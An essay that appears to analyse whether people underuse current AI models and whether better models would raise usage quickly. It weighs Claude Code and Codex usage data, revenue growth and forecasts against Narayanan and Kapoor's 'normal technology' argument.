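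People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns instead of 5%, so they seem to have switched from approving every step to watching for mistakes. But approving each step is the default, so part of the difference may come from people finding a setting they would have wanted from the start. Also, people who disliked delegating to an agent had probably left long before their 750th session.

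Smooth growth has other possible causes. Anthropic says it improves Claude Code daily, and many small improvements would also produce a smooth rise. The mix of users matters too. If the number of users doubles and none of the newcomers start long runs, the longest 0.1% of all turns become the longest 0.2% of the old users' turns, so the measured length falls although nobody has changed their habits. This may have happened from mid-January, when the longest turns got somewhat shorter while the user base doubled in about a month. Anthropic also suggests that people had gone back to more tightly defined work after a holiday spent on hobby projects. If so, the holiday probably accounts for some of the earlier rise.

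The models were also getting better. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Staff who delegated more as the agent failed less were responding to a better model, not learning to use abilities an older one already had.

METR, a research group that tests AI models, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a person nearly five hours. The longest turns in Claude Code lasted only about 42 minutes, but the gap between these figures isn't a direct measure of the deployment overhang, because METR measures how long a task would take a person and Anthropic measures how long the model runs. If the model works ten times as fast as a person, a 42-minute turn covers seven hours of human work, and the gap disappears.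 METR's tests also involve no interruptions and no real consequences. Anthropic acknowledges that the two numbers aren't directly comparable, but still concludes that together they suggest people give models less latitude than the models can handle. The figures on experienced users are better evidence for that conclusion.

Some turns are short because the model stops to ask the user a question. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches. A turn that ends with such a question after ten minutes is short, but it doesn't show that the user is underusing the model.

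### What happened after particular releases

Data from Cursor, a company that sells a code editor with built-in AI, suggest that people take several weeks to start using a new model's abilities. Anthropic's argument from smooth growth assumes that they would do so immediately. *Better AI models enable more ambitious work* (Melas-Kyriazi) describes a study of developers at 500 companies between July 2025 and March 2026, a period that included the releases of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Weekly messages per user rose 44%. Developers first gave the new models more of the same kinds of work, and moved to more complex tasks only after four to six weeks. Over the whole period, low-complexity messages grew 22% and high-complexity messages grew 68%, with most of the high-complexity growth in the last six weeks.

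A sudden gain in ability could therefore appear in the logs as a slow rise in use, especially if the next model arrives before people have finished exploring the last one. The new ability goes unused for weeks rather than years. By contrast, GPT-5's automatic model selection raised the use of reasoning within days, because users did not have to discover it.

The Cursor study has no comparison group, so the rise may also be partly due to new features or general enthusiasm for coding agents that winter. The kinds of work that grew most were documentation (62%), architecture (52%) and code review (51%), while work on the look of interfaces grew 15%. Melas-Kyriazi suggests that developers were generating more code and so had more to document, understand and review. If so, some of the extra use went to handling code that earlier use had produced.

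Programmers' own accounts also single out late 2025. In *November Inflection* (2026), an essay on Martin Fowler's website, a programmer with almost four decades of experience reports last writing code by hand around then. The essay also quotes Willison, who thought small improvements had carried the models across "an invisible capability line". This would fit the break-even rule, since a small gain in reliability can make many tasks worth handing over at once.

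Anthropic sorted the 400,000 Claude Code sessions from its expertise study by what the user was trying to do. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. The share spent running and deploying software grew from 14% to 21%, and the combined share for writing and data analysis grew from about 10% to 20%.

These are shares of sessions, so they don't mean that people did less debugging. If the number of sessions doubled while debugging's share fell from 33% to 19%, the number of debugging sessions would still have risen. The number of users doubled within about a month early in 2026, so total debugging probably rose. The shares show that people were using the tool for a wider range of work, but Anthropic didn't follow the same people over time, so the new kinds of work may have come from new users. Management, sales and legal were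 the fastest-growing occupations outside software.

The estimated value of the average task rose 27% over the same months. Anthropic had a model estimate what each session's work would cost on a freelance marketplace, using real job postings as a guide. The estimated value rose by about 43% for building tasks, 34% for operating tasks and 32% for fixing tasks. The overall average rose less than any of these, so other kinds of work must have gained less, or people must have moved towards cheaper kinds. Anthropic calls the prices coarse and uses them mainly to compare tasks.

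A new model can also take use from older ones without increasing total use. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, tracked daily use from January to April 2025 on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach hundreds of models through one connection. New models gained heavy use within weeks. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell and use of rival models barely changed, so the new model mostly replaced its predecessor. But when Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model that was not among the most capable, no comparable model lost use. Lower prices and higher speed may therefore have opened up more new uses than greater ability did. This compares only two releases on one platform, which grew about fivefold in those months, and some of Gemini's new users may have come from services outside OpenRouter.

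### More users, more requests or more computation

The number of tokens people generate is the product of three things:

tokens = users × requests per user × tokens per request

Token totals can be a misleading measure of how often people use a product. Codex accounted for 64% of enterprise output tokens in June, but OpenAI acknowledges that this share reflects both how often people use Codex and how much output each task produces. If one Codex task generated 60 times as much output as one chat request, Codex would account for 65% of the tokens with only 3% of the requests.

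Far fewer people are involved than one might infer from the 64% figure. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz et al., 2026), a study by OpenAI staff and two academics whom the company paid as contractors, found that 17.3% of organizational users and fewer than 1% of people with personal accounts had used Codex in the 28 days to mid-June. But Codex accounted for 63.3% of the organizations' output tokens and 16.5% of the individuals'. So organizational users who had used Codex generated at least eight times as many output tokens per person as those who hadn't. For individuals, the ratio was about 20 or more.

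The fastest growth that OpenAI reported must also have started from a tiny base, though OpenAI doesn't give the starting number. The number of enterprise employees using Codex each week for legal work was 108 times as high as in February, compared with 5 times for engineers. In the firms whose job titles Johnston and colleagues could classify, the average legal user generated only 1.9% of their tokens with Codex. If adopters used Codex for half their tokens, they would be about 4% of legal users, and a 108th of that is roughly one person in 3,000. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the two sources cover different samples and slightly different dates. The few legal users who had adopted Codex were already generating 17.6% of all the tokens in legal work.

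OpenAI's own lawyers changed their use faster. In January 2026 they hardly used Codex. By early April it produced about 20% of the tokens in later-adopting departments such as legal and recruiting, and a month later about 75%. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), the median legal employee generated 13 times as many tokens in June as in November, and the median researcher 56 times as many. During those months the company ran training sessions, collected feedback and didn't limit staff use. This suggests that lawyers elsewhere could use agents much more if their employers removed obstacles to using them. But token counts don't measure whether the legal work improved, and staff at the company that makes Codex presumably had unusually strong reasons to adopt it.

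Johnston and colleagues also used a model to estimate how long an experienced person would take to complete each request from a random 0.1% of individual users who had allowed OpenAI to train on their data.

| Made at least one request worth | December 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| More than one hour of human work | 35.4% of users | 70.2% |
| More than eight hours | 2.1% | 25.6% |

Sending more requests would by itself raise these shares, because a person who sends thirty is more likely to include a big one than a person who sends three. If each request has a chance *q* of being that big, the share of users who make at least one in *n* requests is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. If the users were similar and their mix of requests unchanged, requests per user would have to grow 2.8 times to produce the first row and 14 times to produce the second. No single increase fits both, so people must also have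 been asking for bigger jobs.

The figures describe what people asked Codex to do, and it may have failed at many of the longest jobs. Some users were probably already asking for more than the models could reliably do. METR estimates that in April, the longest tasks any model could complete 80% of the time were ones that take a person about three hours.

Most of the people who gave Codex hour-long jobs in May were new users. Weekly users grew more than fivefold between January and June. If individual accounts grew at that rate, at most a fifth of May's users were already using Codex in January, so newcomers make up at least 50 of the 70 percentage points in the first row. The eight-hour requests could still have come mostly from early users, because a fifth of all users would nearly be enough to account for them.

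Growth in total computation depends heavily on a few people. Johnston and colleagues found that about two-thirds of organizational and individual Codex users never ran two agents at once during a week in June, compared with only 10.7% of OpenAI's staff. Over the period studied, the heaviest 1% of organizational users increased the hours their agents ran by about 25%, and the heaviest 1% of individual users by about 50%, while the median user still ran Codex only occasionally. Cursor reports that the most active tenth of its users consume nearly two-thirds of all tokens. Among the most active 1%, 86.6% had started a chat while another agent was running, compared with 25.2% of those between the median and the top tenth.

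New products probably drove part of Codex's growth in users. Johnston and colleagues' chart of that growth marks the launch of a Mac app, the opening of Codex to free accounts, a Windows app and an update for office work. The number of individual non-developer users grew 137-fold between August 2025 and June 2026, but people who had never used a command line could hardly have used the earliest version, however good its model was. OpenAI says knowledge workers make up only about 20% of Codex users, and developers are still the largest group.

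### Revenue against forecasts

Revenue is a useful check on the logs, because people and companies pay for what they expect to be worth the money. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue, annualized from recent sales, grew from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. It had roughly tripled in 2024 and grown more than fourfold in 2025, so growth sped up even as the companies became much larger.

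The clearest step followed Opus 4.5. Anthropic's annualized revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, from $9 billion, and this was most of the two companies' combined growth in that period. You and Bye suggest that coding agents had crossed a threshold, much as ChatGPT did when it turned a niche product that made $28 million in 2022 into one earning $1 billion a year in 2023. The companies' combined revenue then took about four months to double again, so the pace may already have eased. (Anthropic counts the full price of sales made through cloud providers and OpenAI counts only its share. This makes their sizes hard to compare but affects growth rates much less.)

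Forecasters mostly underestimated AI companies' revenue. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares predictions from the previous 18 months with what happened. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, expected the two companies to reach $90 billion in annual revenue by the end of 2026, but they reached $100 billion in July. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year may prove too high, though the result would still fall within his range.

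Forecasters also underestimated how much people would use AI at work, but by a smaller margin. Most expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and Todd puts the actual figure at 5.7%. By the second quarter of 2026, the American survey reported by the FRED Blog found that AI assisted with 6.3% of work hours. The two figures may not be strictly comparable, and revenue is global while the survey covers only Americans. Still, workers' reported use rose by about a tenth while revenue tripled over roughly the same period, so most of the new spending must have gone on something other than more people spending more hours with AI, most likely programmers' agents and companies' automated requests.

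In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied several generations of AI coding tools and found that large gains in individual tasks carried over only partly to released software. Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total app use didn't rise.

They attribute this to human steps, such as deciding what to release, that hold up the rest of the work. They estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25, so one is a poor replacement for the other. In the standard formula, if the two start out equally important and human effort stays the same, doubling the AI's contribution raises output by 21%, and no increase, however large, would raise it by more than 26%.

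## Does an overhang mean that better models would add usage slowly?

In Demirer, Musolff and Yang's study, faster coding tools only moderately increased the number of apps, because people still had to decide what to release. Many commentators expect something similar of AI in general. They reason that people who already leave most of a model's abilities unused will also leave a better model's new abilities unused.

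1. People use a small part of what present models can do.
2. Something other than the models' ability holds them back, such as a lack of skill, old habits or an employer's rules.
3. A jump in capability changes only what the models can do.
4. So a jump adds little use at first.

Whether better models would add usage slowly depends on what keeps people from using current ones, because a better model can remove some obstacles. A nurse who avoids a chatbot because checking its answers takes too long would truthfully say that she lacks time, but she may start using a more reliable model.

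People often make the argument more loosely by pointing to low use of AI, which doesn't show how users respond to a better model. Business Standard's *AI is transforming tech, but its wider revolution is still delayed* argues that a model can become much more powerful without most users noticing, and cites a PricewaterhouseCoopers survey in which 14% of workers used generative AI daily and 6% used agents. Sam Altman of OpenAI has called the spread of AI "surprisingly slow" given what is possible, according to Deccan Herald's *AI adoption*.

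### Narayanan and Kapoor's case for slow uptake

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor give the most developed version of the argument in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI with electricity and expect its largest effects to take decades. They separate the invention of new methods, the development of products, the decision of a person or firm to adopt a product, and the wider spread of use through society. They argue that each stage has its own speed limit, so a better model does not by itself speed up the later ones.

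Electricity is their main example. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric power hardly showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned whole buildings around the production line and changed how they organized, hired and trained workers. On this account, a more powerful dynamo halfway through those years would have made little difference.

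They also point out that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. The FRED Blog's figure for the second quarter of 2026 was 6.3%. If the two are comparable, the AI-assisted share of work hours grew by a factor of 1.8 to 12.6 in under two years. Even the low end is fast growth, though from a very small base.

In September 2025, the newsletter AI as Normal Technology published a guide to the essay that applies its argument to better models. The guide says that improvements in capability won't overcome the barriers to diffusion. It therefore advises against taking a disappointing model as support for the theory or a breakthrough as evidence against it. People's habits change slowly but predictably, while institutions may hardly change at all. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology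 despite the obvious drawbacks. The guide adds that AI seldom speeds up the slowest part of a job, because earlier technology has already sped up the parts that were easy to automate.

Some of the evidence in the guide also supports the opposite conclusion. The guide cites the tiny share of ChatGPT users who used a reasoning model before GPT-5 as evidence that people don't always use what they have access to. But it also notes approvingly that GPT-5's automatic choice of model, a product change that came with a new model, raised that share dramatically. Companies often release better models and better products together, so the premise that a jump changes only what models can do is often false.

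The guide also dismisses the famous chart of ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in two months, arguing that those users were curious early adopters and that the next 100 million took about a year. That slowdown did not last, since ChatGPT has now passed a billion users, but the number of users is little evidence of how much they do with it.

A second difficulty is that some of the obstacles in the 2025 essay are faults in the models. Kapoor and Narayanan collected about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what will happen to individuals, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on statistical methods that were decades old, and the essay gives safety as a major reason. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in testing but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. Its developers had trained it on data that included whether a doctor had already prescribed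 antibiotics for sepsis, which would not be available in advance. A tool that worked would remove doctors' good reason for ignoring it, but regulators would still want to see it tested, which could take years.

In 2026, Narayanan repeated the estimate of decades in Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) wrote in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that human and organizational change limits the pace of social transformation "more than progress in capabilities". Their example is medicine, where AI may well find drugs faster but clinical trials still take years.

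This is a claim about AI's effects on society, and it could be true even if usage rises sharply. A drug company could use a hundred times as many tokens to find promising molecules and then wait just as long for the trials. Predicting how much people would use a better model takes a separate argument. Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that attackers avoid most of the barriers. In May 2026 they wrote that someone who wants to cause harm with AI doesn't need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption.

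### Fast but not instant

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects AI to spread fast but not instantly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan cite his prediction that AI will compress a century of progress into a few years as an example of a view that often ignores organizations and regulators. But because he expects some delay, he accepts that those obstacles exist and disagrees only about how long they will last. The growth in Anthropic's sales supports his view that usage will spread fast, but it doesn't show how soon the whole economy will change.

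His colleague Jack Clark goes further, writing in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026) that we are in "the early stages of the singularity", meaning a period in which AI progress transforms the world faster than people can foresee. He told economists and bankers at an IMF meeting in October to expect significant, rapid change. Both men have a stake in a company whose value depends on such expectations, so their forecasts are weaker evidence than the sales.

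The more useful objection is that slow adoption in the past may not predict slow adoption in the future. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Kapoor and Narayanan, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but argues that it does not follow that they will be continuous with those of past technologies. *Bits and Bobs 12/15/25* (2025), a set of notes on technology, describes how adoption could jump once a steadily improving product becomes good enough for most people to replace what they use now. The same notes also support the other side, saying that people discover useful products much more slowly than the technology improves.

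### Three models of one person

How much usage a better model would add depends on why people underuse the current one. Suppose a model can do 60% of a person's tasks, she uses it for 10%, and a new model can do 80%.

If her skill is the limit, she stays at 10%. She already can't use 50 percentage points of what the old model could do, so another 20 won't help her.

If she uses a fixed fraction of what is possible, that fraction is 10 ÷ 60, or one-sixth, so her use rises to 80 ÷ 6, or about 13%. This might happen if she learns new uses from colleagues and hears about roughly one in six of the things the model can do.

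If people use a model for a task only once it reaches that task's break-even success rate, how quickly better models would add usage depends on how close the remaining tasks are to their break-even rates. In the example below, a model "can do" a task if it succeeds at least half the time.

| Share of her tasks | Break-even success rate | Old model succeeds | New model succeeds | Does she use it? |
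|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, quick to check | 50% | 70% | 85% | Already does |
| 25%, slower to check | 80% | 70% | 85% | Only with the new model |
| 25%, very slow to check | 95% | 70% | 85% | No |
| 20%, hard for the old model | 80% | 30% | 55% | No |
| 20%, done in person | None | 0% | 0% | No |

Her use rises from 10% to 35%. All the increase comes from tasks the old model could already do most of the time. The tasks that only the new model can do add nothing yet, because it still fails at them too often. In this toy model, a large overhang is a reason to expect a jump in use, because the overhang contains the tasks closest to being worth handing over.

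The break-even model can also predict no change in use. If the new model succeeded at the second group of tasks 78% of the time instead of 85%, her use would stay at 10%. So a series of releases that hardly affected use is poor evidence of how much the next one will affect it.

The three models also make different predictions about the overhang itself, which is 50 points before the new model arrives.

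| What limits use | Use with the new model | Overhang with the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Skill ceiling | 10% | 70 points |
| Fixed fraction | 13% | 67 points |
| Break-even success rate | 35% | 45 points |

Several of the earlier findings are consistent with a skill ceiling, but they don't show that skill, rather than something else, sets the limit. The mix of topics in ChatGPT, the average hours American work users spend with AI, and the median length of a Claude Code turn hardly changed while models improved.

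ChatBench matches the fixed-fraction assumption most closely, because only part of the better model's advantage reached its users. In the image-generator experiment, old prompts likewise produced only about half of the gain. The match is loose because both experiments measured the quality of the results, not how many tasks people brought to the model. There is also no obvious reason for the fraction to stay fixed, and the assumption is mainly useful as a middle case.

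The break-even model fits what happened in programming. Programmers described a sudden change in late 2025, and over the next few months many more Codex users requested tasks that would take a person a full day. New apps and new customers probably explain some of the increase. The main evidence against the model is the Danish survey, in which workers mostly had no plans to use ChatGPT even for tasks that had passed the break-even point by their own estimates.

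Each of the three models probably describes some users. A programmer can test an agent's code in seconds and often doesn't need permission to try it, so she soon changes how she works when agents become more reliable. A financial adviser whose employer restricts chatbots will behave as if she had a fixed ceiling, however skilled she is.

### Why averages mislead

If people differ this much, the typical user's response says little about total use. Suppose that 100 people use a chatbot. Five of them consume 7 units of computation each and the other 95 consume 1 unit each. The total is

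5 × 7 + 95 × 1 = 130

The five heavy users account for 35 of the 130 units, or 27%. If they double their use and nobody else changes anything, the total rises 27% to 165 units, but the typical user still consumes 1 unit.

The example simplifies OpenAI's data on Plus subscribers by treating users as two groups with a sevenfold gap between them. OpenAI's ratio compares the 95th percentile with the median, so everyone in the top 5% uses at least seven times as much as the median user. Use also varies a great deal among the other 95%. If use follows a lognormal distribution with the same ratio, the top 5% account for about 32% of the total.

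Use is much more concentrated in some products. The most active tenth of Cursor's users consume nearly two-thirds of its tokens, so if they alone doubled their use, total use would rise by nearly two-thirds.

The effect grows when heavy users also respond more strongly to a better model. Suppose that the 95 light users have reached a ceiling, while the five heavy users follow the break-even model and consume 3.5 times as much as before. Total usage rises from 130 to 217.5, or by 67%, but a survey of ordinary users would find almost no change.

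Something like this probably helps explain why AI companies' revenue grew so much faster in 2026 than the hours workers spent with AI. The slow-uptake argument infers total use from what typical people do, and the data on concentration show that this inference doesn't hold.

### How a jump could change the obstacles

In the three models, a new language model is better at tasks but no easier to use. It may also need less skill. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves describe progress in computing as a "ladder of generality", on which each step reduces the effort of getting a computer to do something new. Programmers once had to work out the logic of every task. Machine learning let them collect examples instead, and language models have made it fairly trivial to build something like a translation app. If a new model raised the skill ceiling of the person in the example from 10% of her tasks to 20%,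 her use would double without any training.

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that this trend has not held for important tasks where mistakes are costly. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could only introduce them to harder conditions gradually. Chatbots can also become harder to use as they improve, as the complaints about GPT-6.2 Astra suggest. A stronger model could therefore require more or less skill to use, and companies can partly control this, for example by having the chatbot ask questions before it answers.

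Much of the growth in use may not involve skilled users. A company that has connected a model to its customer service system can often switch to a better one by changing a setting, and its customers don't have to learn anything. A single instruction to agents can also generate a lot of use. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system from one prompt, using 2.6 billion tokens at a cost of $916.92. If an ordinary chatbot exchange takes 2,000 tokens, that equals 1.3 million people asking one question each.

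Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues criticized how Google described the project. The single prompt was "many thousands of lines" long, and Google had built special software to divide the work, restart stuck agents and prevent cheating. Google didn't report how many earlier attempts it had made, and it released neither the code nor the logs. Kapoor and his colleagues still saw the project as further evidence that agents can work on some tasks for a very long time without getting stuck. The project needed plenty of skill, but from very few people, which is another reason why the public's lack of skill doesn't limit total use.

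On the other hand, a jump in capability may come in a form that people have to learn from scratch. Someone who is good at questioning a chatbot may not know how to supervise an agent that works for an hour. The September 2025 guide argues that instant releases make this harder in one respect. People who got the internet in the 1990s had often tried it first at work or at a friend's house, and used it more as prices fell and more websites appeared. With AI, people have to decide whether to use each new ability as soon as they hear about it, and they usually decide not to.

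Organizations have even more to learn. Mollick calls AI a "single-player" technology because a company that gives 10,000 employees a powerful AI has 10,000 private accounts and no advantage as an organization. His own team tried Claude Tag, an Anthropic product that adds Claude to a group chat as a colleague. Nobody knew whether it was an assistant, a peer or a coordinator, and it followed everyone's instructions. A more capable model might do each job better, but the team would still have to decide who gives it instructions. Factories similarly needed a new layout before they benefited from electricity. Organizations needn't take 40 years to adapt, though, since OpenAI's own legal and recruiting departments took up Codex within months.

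### AI research

The first people to use a much better model will probably be the staff of the company that built it, and the evidence on the general public gives no reason to think they would be slow to use it. They are the heaviest users measured so far. OpenAI reports that 95% of its employees use plugins each week, more than four times the share at the corporate customers that use its products most.

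Most of the obstacles that keep other people from using models more are weak or absent at AI laboratories. Staff can try a model before its release, they know how it works, and at OpenAI they had no usage limits. Much of their work is also coding, which suits agents. When a laboratory's researchers don't hand a task to a model, the most likely reason is that the model can't do it well enough yet. The break-even model should therefore fit them better than it fits other users, and a jump in ability should quickly lead to more use.

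Kapoor and Narayanan partly accept that AI research is a special case. In a July lecture that appears in AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan told machine learning researchers that the question of how to adapt was reaching their field first. He said the normal-technology view holds "unless and until" there is a break such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that produces better AI. The 2025 guide also concedes that the thesis is more likely to be wrong if that happens.

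Their doubts about self-improvement are mostly about how much AI would speed up AI research, rather than whether researchers would use it. They argue that the speedup may be small because experiments need computing power and money, some abilities may require data from the real world, and researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas. They also distinguish tasks whose results are easy to verify, where AI has improved rapidly, from open-ended ones. In their own tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers by leading agents. In *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe this as early evidence from two case studies, published in August, and the group plans to repeat the tests with newer models. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November doesn't settle the matter, because mathematicians can check a proof step by step, but nobody can check that way whether a research idea is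 worth pursuing.

Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter on AI research, takes a similar view in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026). He fully agrees that models will surpass people within a few years at the engineering needed to run large numbers of chips. He expects this to make experiments much easier without making the models dramatically different in nature, because progress would then be limited by a shortage of good ideas. If he is right, a laboratory's use of AI could multiply while its research speeds up by much less.

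Faster AI research would also affect the public, because laboratories would release better models sooner. Even the professional developers in Cursor's study needed weeks to adjust to new models, and most people would presumably take longer. If releases came faster than people could adjust, faster research would increase the public overhang. Someone who looked only at ordinary users could easily mistake that increase for a sign that progress in AI no longer mattered much.
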